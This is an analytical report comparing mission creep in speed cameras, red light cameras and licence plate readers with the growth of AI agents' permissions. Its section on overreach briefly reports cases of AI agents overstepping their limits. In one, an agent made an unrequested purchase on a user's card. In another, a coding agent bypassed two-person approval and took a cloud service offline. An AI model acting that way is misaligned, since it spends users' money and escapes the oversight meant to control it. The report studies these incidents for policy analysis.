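# Mission creep in automated enforcement systems as a predictor for AI agent permissions

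## What mission creep is and how to measure it

Mission creep is the step-by-step growth of a system's powers beyond those people first accepted. In many cases of automated enforcement, a legislature allows cameras on a few roads, or a bank installs software that freezes suspicious payments, and some years later the same system covers more people, serves another purpose or carries a heavier penalty. Other systems stayed as they were, and some lost powers or closed. In 2025 and 2026, it became more common for people and companies to delegate authority to AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to do things such as run code, send messages or make payments. An agent tends to start with a short list of permitted actions, and whoever runs it can lengthen the list. Does the history of automated enforcement predict how AI agents' permissions will change?

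Comparing speed cameras with coding agents requires a measure of growth that works for both. It also has to leave open whether the growth was good, because some of it saved lives.

### Enforcement systems, agents and permissions

An automated enforcement system detects a suspected breach of a rule and triggers or recommends a consequence, with little or no human work per case. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides the work into surveillance, analysis and action. With a red light camera, a sensor takes a picture when a car enters the junction after the light has changed, software reads the number plate and looks up the registered owner, and a machine prints and mails the ticket. A government can automate any one of these stages and leave people in the others. The paper's own definition is narrower than the one used here, since it requires unattended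 sensors and a crime. A welfare algorithm compares records instead of using a sensor, and the breach it looks for may be only an overpayment, but this report includes it because the person who gets the bill is in much the same position as the driver who gets the ticket.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives inputs, reasons over them with some autonomy and takes actions toward goals its user has set. This definition fits most products now on sale. A permission states what the agent may do, on which resources, and whether a human must approve first. It can be much more specific than a yes or a no, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of read-only access to particular rows of a dataset. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a well-scoped grant limits resources,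 operations, the arguments passed to them, time, purpose and onward delegation, whereas an unscoped grant gives the agent authority it can reuse from one task to the next.

### Koops's definition

Scholars of data and surveillance usually call mission creep "function creep". In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. Writers assumed that readers knew what it meant, and Koops thought this left the writers unable to say exactly what was wrong when a system acquired a new use. Koops defined function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...".

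In Koops's definition, "proper activity" means what the system ought to be doing, which can be less than what it does. "Transformative" means that the change produces a different kind of system, not just more of the same activity. "Imperceptibly" means that people did not notice the transformation while it was happening, and "therewith contestable" means that the change is open to dispute because nobody had the chance to argue about it at the time. Koops adds that "function creep" is a pejorative. A speaker who uses it in debate asserts that a seemingly linear change is really non-linear, and demands a discussion of the difference in quality.

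The Danish police DNA database illustrates the point about linearity. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) traces its history. Denmark set it up in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes, including homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary never came up in six years of political debate, and the police could not register people charged with it, but the rules let them store unidentified profiles from any crime scene.

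In the autumn of 2000 the police on the island of Bornholm, facing what they called an epidemic of burglaries, began collecting the cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles burglars left behind. A newer laboratory technique could produce a DNA profile from the saliva. The police took a blood sample from anyone they charged with burglary and compared it with the stored profiles, but did not add it to the database, which would have been illegal. One early match led to 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts took up the method, and by 2004 unidentified burglary profiles greatly outnumbered all other profiles combined. In 2005 parliament agreed to let the police register burglars as well, along with most other people charged with crimes that carry a prison sentence.

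In the linear view, one more bottle in an evidence bag is more of the same and needs no more defence than the last. But together the bottles turned a tool for murder and rape cases into one that held mostly burglary traces, and for four years no legislature had decided to make that change. The tool also caught burglars, and Bøge and Lauritsen stress that creep is not necessarily bad.

### Creep and open expansion

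If creep has to be imperceptible, then a legislature openly debating and voting for a larger system is not an example of it. Swedish surveillance law shows why the distinction between creep and open expansion isn't clear-cut.

*Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Markus Naarttijärvi, Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces how Sweden expanded preventive surveillance. A 1973 act allowed preventive phone tapping, under a court order, of foreigners whom the state believed to belong to terrorist organisations but could not deport because of the danger they would face. It usually affected between zero and three people a year. In the late 1980s, two official inquiries considered and rejected wider powers, and one called further exceptions "out of the question". In 2007, Sweden gave its Security Service a broader mandate for preventive surveillance. The government argued that this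 was no significant departure because the rules for deportable foreigners already existed. A 2012 law then gave police access to historical communications metadata under even looser conditions. Lawmakers made all these changes publicly and by statute, and presented each one after the first as unexceptional.

So publicity alone does not separate open expansion from creep. A better test is what the people who approve a new power compare it with. The inquiries of the 1980s compared the proposal with the ordinary rules of criminal procedure, while the government of 2007 compared it with the previous exception. The attacks of 2001 and those in London and Madrid happened in between, so the choice of comparison cannot fully explain the different answers. An expansion is open when those who approve it compare the enlarged system with the one people first accepted and debate the whole change, and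 it is creep when they look only at the latest step, even if every vote is on the record. By this test, the Swedish law of 2007 is creep. The Danish vote of 2005 is harder to place, since parliament voted openly on a practice that the police had already made normal.

Not everyone would accept or want such a test. *It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009) uses "function creep" for changes in how a technology is used, especially added uses, whether or not they are hidden. *Function creep* (Prins, 2011) describes it as an inherent feature of innovation that puts privacy and data quality at risk. The sharpest criticism of Koops comes from *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute. Kornweitz argues that creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate, because developers build systems such as face recognition for customers to repurpose. In Kornweitz's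 view, treating creep as an exception falsely implies that somebody had the system under control, and whoever has the power to define a system's proper purpose also decides what counts as a deviation.

Kornweitz is right that someone decides what counts as a system's "proper activity". But if every algorithmic system creeps all the time, the word "creep" no longer distinguishes the Danish database from one that stayed within its list of crimes, and a forecast depends on that difference. One way around this is to measure growth from the powers written down in the statute, contract or launch announcement when people accepted the system, rather than from its "proper" purpose. This measure records whether a system grew, but not whether it should have.

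### Overreach

Mission creep also differs from overreach, in which an agent acts outside the authority its user granted. In mission creep, the grant itself expands. The Bornholm police would have overreached if they had registered the burglars they charged. Instead, they kept to the letter of their authority and found a new use for it.

Wang and colleagues, who sorted 695 documented incidents by type of failure, draw a similar distinction. One incident they class as a "boundary violation" involved a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen and charged about $31 to the journalist's card. They use "overextension of delegated authority" for permissions that are given for one purpose but gradually extend to broader activities, or that outlast the conditions under which they were given. For example, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning cached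 copies from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private.

Some incidents fall between the two. In December 2025 Amazon's Kiro coding agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person approval that production changes normally need and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues count this as overextension. Nobody had decided that an agent should take the engineer's place in the approval process, but it did, using access that was technically valid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls the general pattern "authority drift", meaning that by the time a request reaches a tool, the permission in effect has become broader, longer-lived or harder to attribute than the one granted at the start of the task.

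### Six axes of authority

"More powerful" can mean several things. Naarttijärvi found that Swedish surveillance had developed along three axes: the depth of the picture it gives of a person, the width of the group it can reach, and the safeguards around it. Safeguards deserve a separate axis because weakening them loosens the checks on a power without changing its purpose, and these changes attract little political interest because they are technical. Six axes work better than three for a comparison with agents.

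| Axis | Question | Growth in an enforcement system | Growth in an agent's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is it for? | A DNA database for murder cases serves burglary cases | Permission to sort mail extends to answering it |
| Coverage | Which places, hours and people? | Cameras at ten junctions become cameras at fifty | Access to one folder becomes access to the whole disk |
| Users | Who may use it? | Foreign police forces may search a national database | Other staff, or other agents, may give it tasks |
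| Sanction | What can it do to someone? | A warning letter becomes a fine | Reading files becomes deleting them |
| Human review | Who checks? | An officer who read every case now reads a sample | The agent no longer asks before each command |
| Duration | When does it end? | A two-year pilot loses its end date | Approval for one session becomes approval for good |

Five of the six axes correspond to limits in a well-scoped grant. The sixth, human review, is part of an agent's permission through the approval prompt, a request that a human allow one specific action before the agent takes it. Less human review counts as more authority on this axis.

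A cautious way to combine the six axes is to count a system as having grown only if it has more authority on at least one axis and less on none, and as having shrunk only in the opposite case. If it has more authority on some axes and less on others, the change is mixed. Mixed changes are common. For example, Sweden's 2012 metadata law let law enforcement agencies authorise their own requests. In 2019, after a ruling by the EU's highest court, Sweden gave that decision to prosecutors, which made human review stricter, but in the same year it removed a limit on the intelligence reports that its police could receive.

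A hypothetical town bans lawn watering in summer. Smart meters on its 400 largest properties flag heavy use on banned days, a clerk checks each flag, and the owner pays a $200 fine. The next year, the council extends the meters to all 6,000 homes and replaces the fine with a warning letter. Coverage has grown fifteenfold, the sanction has shrunk, and the other four axes are unchanged. If one home in twenty breaks the ban, the town goes from issuing 20 fines, worth $4,000, to sending 300 letters and collecting nothing. This is creep measured by the number of homes watched, but a retreat measured by fines. The owners of the largest properties are better off, while the other 5,600 households are monitored for the first time. Any overall measure has to weigh being watched against being fined, and people will reasonably disagree about how to do that.

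Agents raise the same difficulty. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study agents that gain new skills and tools after deployment. They note that the authority a task requires may rise, fall or become incomparable with what it was before.

When an agent changes, what it can do under an old grant changes too, and none of the six axes captures this. Naarttijärvi documents the equivalent in Sweden, where legislators reused the same assessment of metadata almost word for word over decades. In the 1960s metadata meant the numbers dialled from a landline, but later it included the location of a mobile phone from minute to minute. The power had barely changed on paper, yet it had become far more intrusive. A fixed permission can likewise become more intrusive when a more capable model takes over the work, so the record needs to include the date and the technology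 as well as the six axes.

### How the cases were chosen

The evidence comes from six groups of systems: traffic cameras, licence plate readers, filters that block or remove online content, fraud freezes on bank accounts and benefit cards, automated welfare debts, and a US benefits eligibility check that officials extended to voter rolls. Each is documented well enough to compare what people first accepted with what came later. The sample is not random, and relying on documented systems biases it, because the documentation usually exists because someone fought over the system. A town whose cameras do exactly what they did fifteen years ago gets no lawsuit or journal article. The vocabulary is skewed too, since "function creep" appears in hundreds of publications a year and there is no comparable term for a system whose use did not expand.

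Published cases can greatly overstate how often systems grow. Suppose 20 of 100 systems grew, and reporters and scholars wrote about 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 80. Three quarters of the published cases would then involve growth, even though only one in five systems grew. Nobody knows the real figures for automated enforcement, which limits any forecast made from its best-known cases.

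A partial remedy is to search deliberately for programmes that shrank. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) did this for government systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and found 61 that authorities had paused, cancelled or banned. Of these, 31 were already in use, 9 had reached a pilot, 3 were still in development, and 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on face recognition. These cases refute the idea that such systems only ever grow, but they don't give a rate of cancellation, because there were no public registries from which to count the systems that continued. The search also relied on experts' memories, media accounts and official documents, so it could easily have missed programmes that agencies dropped quietly. It would tend to find cancellations that drew press attention, and Redden and colleagues report investigative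 or critical coverage in 17 of the 31 cancellations of working systems.

The six groups therefore include reversals as well as expansions. The case studies of Redden and colleagues include Australia's automated welfare debts and Michigan's automated fraud findings, both of which ended. Hartzog and colleagues note that 59 percent of voters in Arlington, Texas, supported a ban on red light cameras in 2015. Expansion can also stall without anyone cancelling it. A European network to link national DNA databases was due in August 2011, but it was only partly working when Bøge and Lauritsen wrote about it years later, because software was incompatible and some governments could not find majorities for the necessary laws.

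Systems that neither grew nor ended in a scandal are still under-represented, and the record on agents has the same gap. Wang and colleagues took their incidents from two public repositories of reported failures, and they warn that their counts show what people documented, which may differ greatly from how often each failure occurs. Neither repository includes cases where a user gave an agent wider permissions and came to no harm.

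## Traffic cameras in New York and the decline of red light cameras elsewhere

The growth of New York City's speed camera program is easier to trace than that of most automated enforcement, because the city needs the state's permission to add zones or hours, and each permission is a dated law. Between 2013 and 2022, the program expanded from 20 school zones to 750, and from school hours to all hours. Over roughly the same period, many other US communities gave up their red light cameras, which serve a similar purpose and also have good safety evidence.

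### From school hours in 20 zones to all hours in 750

In 2013 the state legislature let the city try speed cameras near schools. According to Streetsblog Empire State's *Cuomo Signs Speed Cam Bill Into Law*, the law allowed 20 cameras, which could run only during school or after-school activities and for a short time before and after. It capped tickets at $50 and expired after five years. The city issued its first ticket in January 2014. That June the legislature raised the limit to 140 zones at the city's urging, according to the city transportation department's 2024 report, *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program*.

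The five-year term ran out in the summer of 2018. Republican lawmakers blocked a renewal, and Governor Andrew Cuomo brought the cameras back by executive order before the school year began, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Hochul Signs Speed Camera Reauthorization, Enforcement Continues Through 2030* (2025). Frost (2019) reported in *New York City reinstates and expands school zone speed camera program* that Cuomo signed a new law on May 12, 2019.

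The new law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2019), restored the old one and greatly expanded it. It raised the limit to 750 zones and let the cameras run on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., whether or not school was in session. It also allowed cameras on any street within 1,320 feet (a quarter of a mile) of a school, where previously the street also had to pass the school. A circle of that radius covers about 0.2 square miles, so 750 circles that did not overlap would cover roughly half the city's land. The act also made warning signs compulsory and required the city to report every year instead of once. It treated the lapsed provisions as having been in force since the summer of 2018, so legally there was no gap.

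In 2022 Mayor Eric Adams asked for city control of the cameras, so the city would no longer depend on the legislature for renewals. The legislature refused but let the cameras run at all hours starting August 1 that year. The latest renewal, in June 2025, lasts until July 1, 2030. By Streetsblog Empire State's count, 22 Assembly members and 21 senators voted against it.

| Year | Change | Axes affected |
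|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20 zones, around school hours, for five years | Starting point |
| 2014 | 140 zones | Coverage |
| 2018 | The law lapses and the governor restores the cameras by order | Duration shrinks, then recovers |
| 2019 | 750 zones, more widely defined, on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., until July 2022 | Coverage, purpose, duration |
| 2022 | All hours, until July 2025 | Coverage, purpose, duration |
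| 2025 | Renewal until July 2030 | Duration |
| 2026 | Compulsory speed limiters after 16 tickets in 12 months, from May 2027 | Sanction |

Listing purpose among the axes is a judgement, because the offence is the same as in 2013 and the statute still calls the places "school speed zones". But a camera that tickets a driver at 3 a.m. on a Sunday in August is not protecting pupils on their way to class, and NYC DOT says openly that it spreads the cameras out so that drivers will think there could be one anywhere. A programme for protecting schoolchildren has become one for slowing traffic across the city.

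Coverage has also grown faster than the cap suggests, because the cap limits zones, not cameras. By January 2025, NYC DOT was operating more than 2,400 cameras (NYC DOT, 2025). The number of zones had grown about 38-fold since 2013, and the number of cameras about 120-fold.

The rules still require a city technician to check the images before a ticket goes out, but in 2023 that meant about 16,000 tickets a day. The growth in users happened outside the city. The legislature has authorised school-zone cameras in Poughkeepsie, under the New York State Senate's *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply with certain posted maximum* (2026), and in Ithaca, under a bill signed in August 2026 and recorded in FastDemocracy's *Establishes a school speed zone camera demonstration program* (2026).

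Most of this expansion was open. Lawmakers voted on each step in public, and the city's reports to them start from the 20 zones of 2013, so they could see how much the programme had grown.

### The evidence behind the growth

NYC DOT found that the average camera issued 94 percent fewer tickets a day in 2023 than at the start of the programme, and supporters quote this figure more than any other. The 2023 average was about seven a day, which implies nearly 120 at the start. The department treats the drop as a fall in speeding, and much of it must be, but two other factors also affect the figure.

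One is plate fraud, since drivers who cover, deface or fake their plates cannot be ticketed. The share of camera events that the city rejected, for this and other reasons, rose from about 10 percent to 45 percent. Correcting for rejections reduces the 94 percent fall to about 90 percent, so fraud explains little of it. The other is siting, which is harder to correct for. The city gives priority to places with bad records of speeding or crashes, so later cameras probably went to calmer streets and lowered the average without anyone slowing down.

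Figures for individual roads avoid most of that problem. New York City's *Automated Safety Enforcement*, a briefing in which the city argued for looser rules, lists nine main roads where daily violations fell by 81 to 89 percent between the first month of enforcement and December 2020. The city chose which roads to list, and the average drop across all its camera locations was smaller at that date, though still large, at 72 percent.

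Reducing injuries matters more than reducing tickets, but the evidence for it is weaker. On the roads that got cameras in 2022, injuries and deaths fell from 1,085 in 2021 to 1,052 in 2023, or 3 percent. On stretches of the same roads more than a quarter of a mile from any camera, they rose from 3,068 to 3,415, or 11 percent. NYC DOT adds the two changes together and reports 14 percent fewer injuries and deaths at the camera sites. If injuries and deaths at those sites had risen at the same rate as on the other stretches, there would have been about 1,208 in 2023. The actual number was 13 percent lower. Because of chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 4 to 21 percent, even if every injury is treated as an independent event.

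The comparison accounts well for citywide trends, such as the rise in reckless driving after 2020, but less well for how the city picks sites. If a street gets a camera after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better with or without the camera.

The case for round-the-clock operation rested on New York City's figure that 31 percent of deaths on its streets in 2021 happened in camera zones at times when the law barred the cameras from running. But NYC DOT's breakdown shows that fatal crashes in the camera zones were slightly less frequent per hour when the cameras were off. Of the 143 fatal crashes there that year, 66, or 46 percent, happened on weekends or weekday nights, which make up 88 of the 168 hours in a week, or 52 percent. The 31 percent also includes deaths unrelated to speed.

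The same briefing included a better argument, that drivers were more likely to trigger a camera at night, when streets were emptier. In June 2021, 7 percent of passing vehicles triggered one at 3 a.m. on Wednesdays, compared with 0.7 percent at 5 p.m. on Tuesdays. The city had this data because the cameras registered fast vehicles even at hours when it could not issue tickets.

The results support the city, since the longer hours probably did prevent injuries. In the year after the cameras began running at all hours, injuries at camera sites fell by 7.6 percent during the newly covered times, while injuries at sites without cameras rose by 1.4 percent. During the day, when the cameras had already been running, injuries rose by similar amounts in the two groups, 3.7 and 5.6 percent. If camera streets differed from other streets in some way unrelated to enforcement, the difference should have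 appeared by day as well.

### The limits built into the programme

Camera speeding tickets have carried light penalties from the start. The current law, the New York State Senate's *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply with certain posted maximum* (2025), keeps the maximum fine at $50, plus up to $25 for failing to respond. Tickets apply only when a driver exceeds the limit by more than 10 miles an hour. The ticket goes to the vehicle's owner, does not count as a conviction, stays off the driving record and cannot affect insurance. A police officer's speeding ticket, by comparison, carries a fine of $90 to $600 for a first offence, an $88 surcharge and at least four points on the driver's licence.

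Under the statute, the city may use the photographs only to decide whether the owner owes the fine, and it must destroy them once the case is closed or a year has passed, whichever is later. Police and prosecutors can obtain them with a search warrant or a subpoena signed by a judge. NYC DOT's 2024 report suggested loosening the limit on use by letting agencies with similar cameras, such as toll operators, pool their photographs to catch people with fraudulent plates. That would make the cameras more like plate readers, which let police search records of past journeys.

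The program also limits who gains from the fines. The company that supplies the cameras gets no share of them, and they go into the city's general fund instead of the transportation department's budget. NYC DOT concludes that neither the vendor nor the agencies have a reason to want more tickets. The city as a whole still benefits, and it collected about $310 million in 2023. The department also states that the city has spent nearly six times as much on Vision Zero, its campaign to end traffic deaths, as the cameras have raised, but this is true only after subtracting the cameras' costs. The spending is a little over twice the full $1.06 billion in fines up to 2023.

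### Speed limiters after 16 tickets

A flat $50 fine does little to stop someone who is willing to keep paying it. More than 44,000 vehicles received ten or more speed camera tickets in 2021. New York City asked the state for the power to raise the fine for repeat offenders but did not get it. NYC DOT later found that vehicles with more than 20 tickets in a year were five times as likely as others to be in a crash that killed or severely injured someone. In its report, the department proposed requiring the owners of such vehicles to install a speed limiter.

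The legislature agreed in May 2026. According to the New York State Senate's *Installation and operation of intelligent speed assistance devices* (2026), if a vehicle's owner is found liable for 16 speed camera tickets issued within 12 months, the city orders the owner to install a device that holds the vehicle to the posted limit. The device has a manual override for when traffic requires it. The order also covers any other vehicle the owner has. The first order lasts 12 months, the second 24 and the third 36, and any later order has no fixed end. The owner pays for the device unless the household is too poor. The law takes effect on May 26, 2027, counts only violations from that date and expires in July 2032. The programme cannot start until the city passes its own law to set it up.

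Only tickets from speed cameras in school zones count towards the 16, though some accounts of the law also include red light tickets. The confusion probably comes from an earlier draft. Streetsblog NYC's *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul’s ‘Stop Super Speeders’ Proposal* explains that the original bill would have applied after six speed or red light tickets and affected about 150,000 drivers across the state. In 2025 lawmakers raised the threshold to 16 and dropped the red light tickets, which cut the number of affected drivers to fewer than 18,000. A proposed expansion can therefore shrink a great deal before it becomes law.

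The law still clearly increases the sanction. The maximum for each ticket remains $50, and a ticket carries no points. But the transportation department told drivers in its 2024 report that camera tickets never led to suspension of a vehicle's registration, and from 2027 accumulated tickets can. An owner who ignores an order to install the device faces a fine of $1,500 to $2,500, and the state can then suspend the registration.

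This makes errors more serious. In 2023 owners contested only about 3 percent of tickets, and the city's finance department cleared the owner in 14 percent of the hearings it held. Owners who contest probably have better cases than those who pay, so the error rate for all tickets is likely much lower. Still, someone who thinks a $50 ticket is wrong may reasonably pay it to save the trouble. An owner who later receives an order for a limiter can contest the order but cannot reopen tickets that are already final. The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend part U1 of chapter 62* (2026), the budget bill that contained the limiter law, addresses part of this problem by requiring every speed camera ticket to carry a prominent warning about the 16-ticket rule.

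The evidence for limiters comes mainly from the city's own vehicles. Streetsblog NYC's *City’s In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026) reports that speeding in the municipal fleet fell by nearly two-thirds after the city installed limiters. The city can discipline the employees who drive those vehicles, so private owners who resent the device may respond less well. As a penalty, a limiter has the advantage over a licence suspension of letting people keep driving.

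In a statement titled *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Super Speeders Act Included in State Budget* (New York State Senate, 2026), the bill's sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, promised to keep strengthening the programme, "just as I did with the speed and red light camera programs".

### The decline of red light cameras

In the United States as a whole, by contrast, the number of communities using red light cameras has fallen. It peaked at 533 in 2012 and was down to 467 by 2015, according to *Turning off red light cameras costs lives, new research shows* (2016) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. By September 2025 it was 343, according to IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025).

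These figures count communities, not cameras. New York City counted as one community when it had red light cameras at 150 intersections, and it still counts as one now that the state has raised its limit to 600. The number of local governments willing to run the cameras has clearly fallen, but the total number of cameras may have fallen by less than a third, or not at all.

Public opposition is part of the reason for the decline of red light cameras outside New York. IIHS blames a "vocal minority" and points to surveys that found strong support in communities with cameras, but opponents were a majority in the 2015 vote in Arlington, Texas. Texas banned red light cameras statewide in 2019. Opponents also have a real safety argument, because some drivers brake hard to avoid a ticket and are hit from behind. In a review of 35 studies, IIHS found that the cameras increased rear-end crashes by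 21 percent where no cars had automatic braking. They still reduced injury crashes by about a fifth, because the side-on collisions they prevent are much more dangerous.

Money probably matters too. A camera that deters violations issues fewer tickets, so its income falls while its running costs stay much the same. A New York speed camera that issued 120 tickets a day at $50 each would bring in about $2.2 million a year if everyone paid. At seven tickets a day, it would bring in about $130,000. New York kept adding cameras, so its total income could rise while the income from each camera fell. A town with cameras at five junctions and no plans for more would lose most of its camera income. If it had promised voters that the cameras would pay for themselves, it would then have to choose between subsidising them and closing them.

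Supporters of cameras disagree about how cities should use the revenue. Speakers at a 2016 IIHS forum advised cities to keep it out of the general fund and spend it on traffic safety, so that the public would see the cameras as a safety measure. NYC DOT argues the opposite, because a safety programme funded by fines needs people to keep breaking the law. New York's arrangement avoids that dependence, but it makes it harder to answer the accusation that the cameras exist to raise money.

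Ending a red light camera programme appears to lead to more deaths. IIHS studied 14 cities that turned off their cameras between 2010 and 2014, and compared their crash rate trends with those of 29 cities in the same regions that kept their cameras. In the cities that stopped, the rate of fatal crashes caused by running a red light was 30 percent higher than it would have been with the cameras on. The rate of all fatal crashes at junctions with traffic lights was 16 percent higher, which the researchers equate to 63 additional deaths.

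The study is weakened by a problem common in such comparisons, because the 14 cities chose to stop using cameras. If a city turned off its cameras because it was short of money and cut traffic policing at the same time, some of the extra deaths would be due to the policing cut. Fatal red light crashes are also rare, with 709 deaths nationwide in 2014, so a result from 14 cities is bound to be imprecise.

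The other half of the research makes the result more believable. In 57 cities that switched cameras on and kept them, the researchers estimated 21 percent fewer fatal red light crashes than there would have been without cameras, and 14 percent fewer fatal crashes of all kinds at junctions with lights. Undoing those reductions would mean rises of 27 and 16 percent, very close to the 30 and 16 percent found in the cities that stopped. Some caution is warranted because insurers fund IIHS, which openly campaigns for cameras. But insurers gain when there are fewer crashes, so they have little reason to back a device that doesn't prevent them.

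### Why cameras grew in one place and shrank in others

The type of camera does not explain the difference. New York City has expanded both red light and speed cameras, while a neighboring suburban county abolished its speed cameras within a year of introducing them.

Nassau County, on Long Island, approved school-zone speed cameras by 19 votes to 0 in June 2014 and repealed them by the same margin that December, according to Newsday's *Nassau Legislature to vote on repeal of school zone speed camera program*. Legislators refused the camera vendor's request for a suspension instead. Tickets cost $80, and the repeal left the county's budget about $30 million short, as Long Island Press' *Nassau Repeals School Zone Speed Cameras* (2014) reported. Neighbouring Suffolk County had announced a week earlier that it would not start its own programme. After a year of analysis, Suffolk County (2014)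 said its research did not support one.

Good evidence was not enough to save a programme. Nassau's county executive said the county's cameras had cut speeding by 70 percent, and IIHS published evidence for red light cameras in 2011, before the number of communities using them began to fall. Evidence helped New York City because the city kept producing it and had allies who used it. When the transportation department published its results in January 2025, campaign groups called for a permanent programme, speed limiters, and cameras to catch drivers who block bus and bike lanes.

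Camera placement also mattered. New York started with 20 zones and favoured dangerous streets, while Nassau put roughly one camera in each school district, all within a few months. News 12 Long Island's *Nassau GOP to repeal speed zone cameras* describes a Newsday analysis that found no accidents during likely school hours, from 2009 to 2013, in 57 of the county's 76 zones. This made the cameras look like a way of raising money, which the county had counted on, though it does not prove they were useless, since a street can be dangerous for years before anyone gets hurt. In a few months the cameras produced more than 200,000 tickets, about one for every seven residents.

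Those residents also elected the county legislature. In New York City, half of the speed camera tickets in 2023 went to vehicles registered outside the city, and many city households have no car. A city politician who supports cameras therefore annoys fewer voters than a suburban one, and pleases more people who walk. This is an inference from two neighbouring places, but it would also help explain why the city kept asking for more cameras while the state legislature resisted.

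New York's programme could have ended in 2018, when it lost its legal basis because one party in the state legislature declined to renew it. It survived because Governor Cuomo acted alone and Democrats won control of the state senate that November. Six months later Cuomo signed the law that allowed 750 zones.

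## Licence plate readers

Each expansion of the zones or hours of New York's speed cameras took a new state law. Licence plate readers have spread across the United States with much less legislation, and police now use them for purposes that few councils discussed when buying them. Most of these uses required no new equipment or vote, because an officer only had to run a different search.

### How a plate reader works

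A plate reader photographs every passing car, unlike a speed camera, which produces evidence against drivers who exceed the limit. Software reads the plate, notes the make, model and colour, and uploads the record to a database with the time and place.

The system immediately compares the plate with police watch lists, called hotlists, which include stolen vehicles, missing people and suspected gang members. If it finds a match, it alerts the local police. It also keeps the records of cars that match nothing, so that officers can later look up where a car has been. In *EFF's Policy Position on ALPR Surveillance*, Hamid, Schwartz and Tsukayama (2026) describe the result as a searchable map of everywhere a driver goes. EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants automated licence plate readers (ALPRs) abolished. The description overstates what a handful of cameras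 can record, but it becomes more accurate as a town adds cameras.

Officers can search licence plate reader data without a plate number. In June 2025, police in Tempe, Arizona, searched 425 camera networks in connection with a protest, and EFF concluded from the log that they were looking for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period.

Suppose a school district wants to know whether a pupil lives within its boundaries. Speed cameras could help only if they were altered to record law-abiding drivers and the law were changed to let the school see the pictures. With plate readers, an officer only has to type in the parents' plate number and a few words in a box marked "reason". The search also covers journeys the parents made before anyone thought of using the cameras this way.

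### From local cameras to a national network

Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, dominates the American market. According to Techdirt, a technology blog that is very hostile to the company, Flock first sold its cameras to gated communities and then to the police. Indianapolis Monthly's *Understanding The Rise In ALPRs On Highways* puts Flock's customers at more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, 6,000 communities and 1,000 businesses.

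Each police force chooses whether to share its records with nearby forces, the whole state or the whole country. About three quarters of Flock's police customers share nationally, according to the ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group. A single search can therefore cover thousands of networks. *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026) reports that on May 7, 2025, an officer in Goshen searched 6,474 networks with 82,413 cameras and gave "idk" as the reason.

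National sharing can give more agencies access to a town's licence plate records without any further decision by the town. Each police force that joined the national network could search the records of the eight cameras in Santa Cruz, California, although the city council had never approved national sharing. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that Santa Cruz and several other California cities found out only afterwards that their records had gone into the network, even though state law forbids them to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies.

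The reach of the network became widely known after a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,000 cameras in May 2025 for a woman who, it said, had given herself an abortion. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, notes that the search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The sheriff said that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) instead reports that the deputy searched at the request of an abusive partner. The database is published by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers. Whichever account is right, towns in Washington and Illinois had supplied the records without a say in whether a Texas sheriff could use them for this purpose.

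### Immigration enforcement

The same month, reporters at the news site 404 Media found that local police had run more than 4,000 searches for federal immigration purposes. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock, so its officers asked local police to run searches on their behalf. *Reported: ICE using automated license-plate-reader cameras*, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline of press reports and official statements, records that journalists later found nearly 3,000 immigration-related searches in a year of logs from Virginia. The state's police and sheriffs had said they would not use their systems for immigration enforcement, but agencies elsewhere could search Virginia's cameras through the national network.

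These two counts should not be added together, because a nationwide search appears in the log of every network it covers. A single search can therefore appear in thousands of logs. Many of the searches in the Virginia logs may never have found a car in Virginia.

In its defence, Flock says that ICE has no "direct access" to its platform and that each customer alone decides whom to share with. The company's record makes this less reassuring. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied that Flock had any federal contracts, but in August 2025 he acknowledged pilot programmes with US Customs and Border Protection and with Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative arm. He said the pilots were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl, and that some of the company's public statements had been unintentionally inaccurate. Flock paused the pilots and stopped adding federal users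 to its statewide and nationwide searches.

Researchers at the University of Washington found that at least eight police agencies in Washington state had shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol during 2025. They also found at least ten agencies whose records the Border Patrol could reach without the agency's explicit permission.

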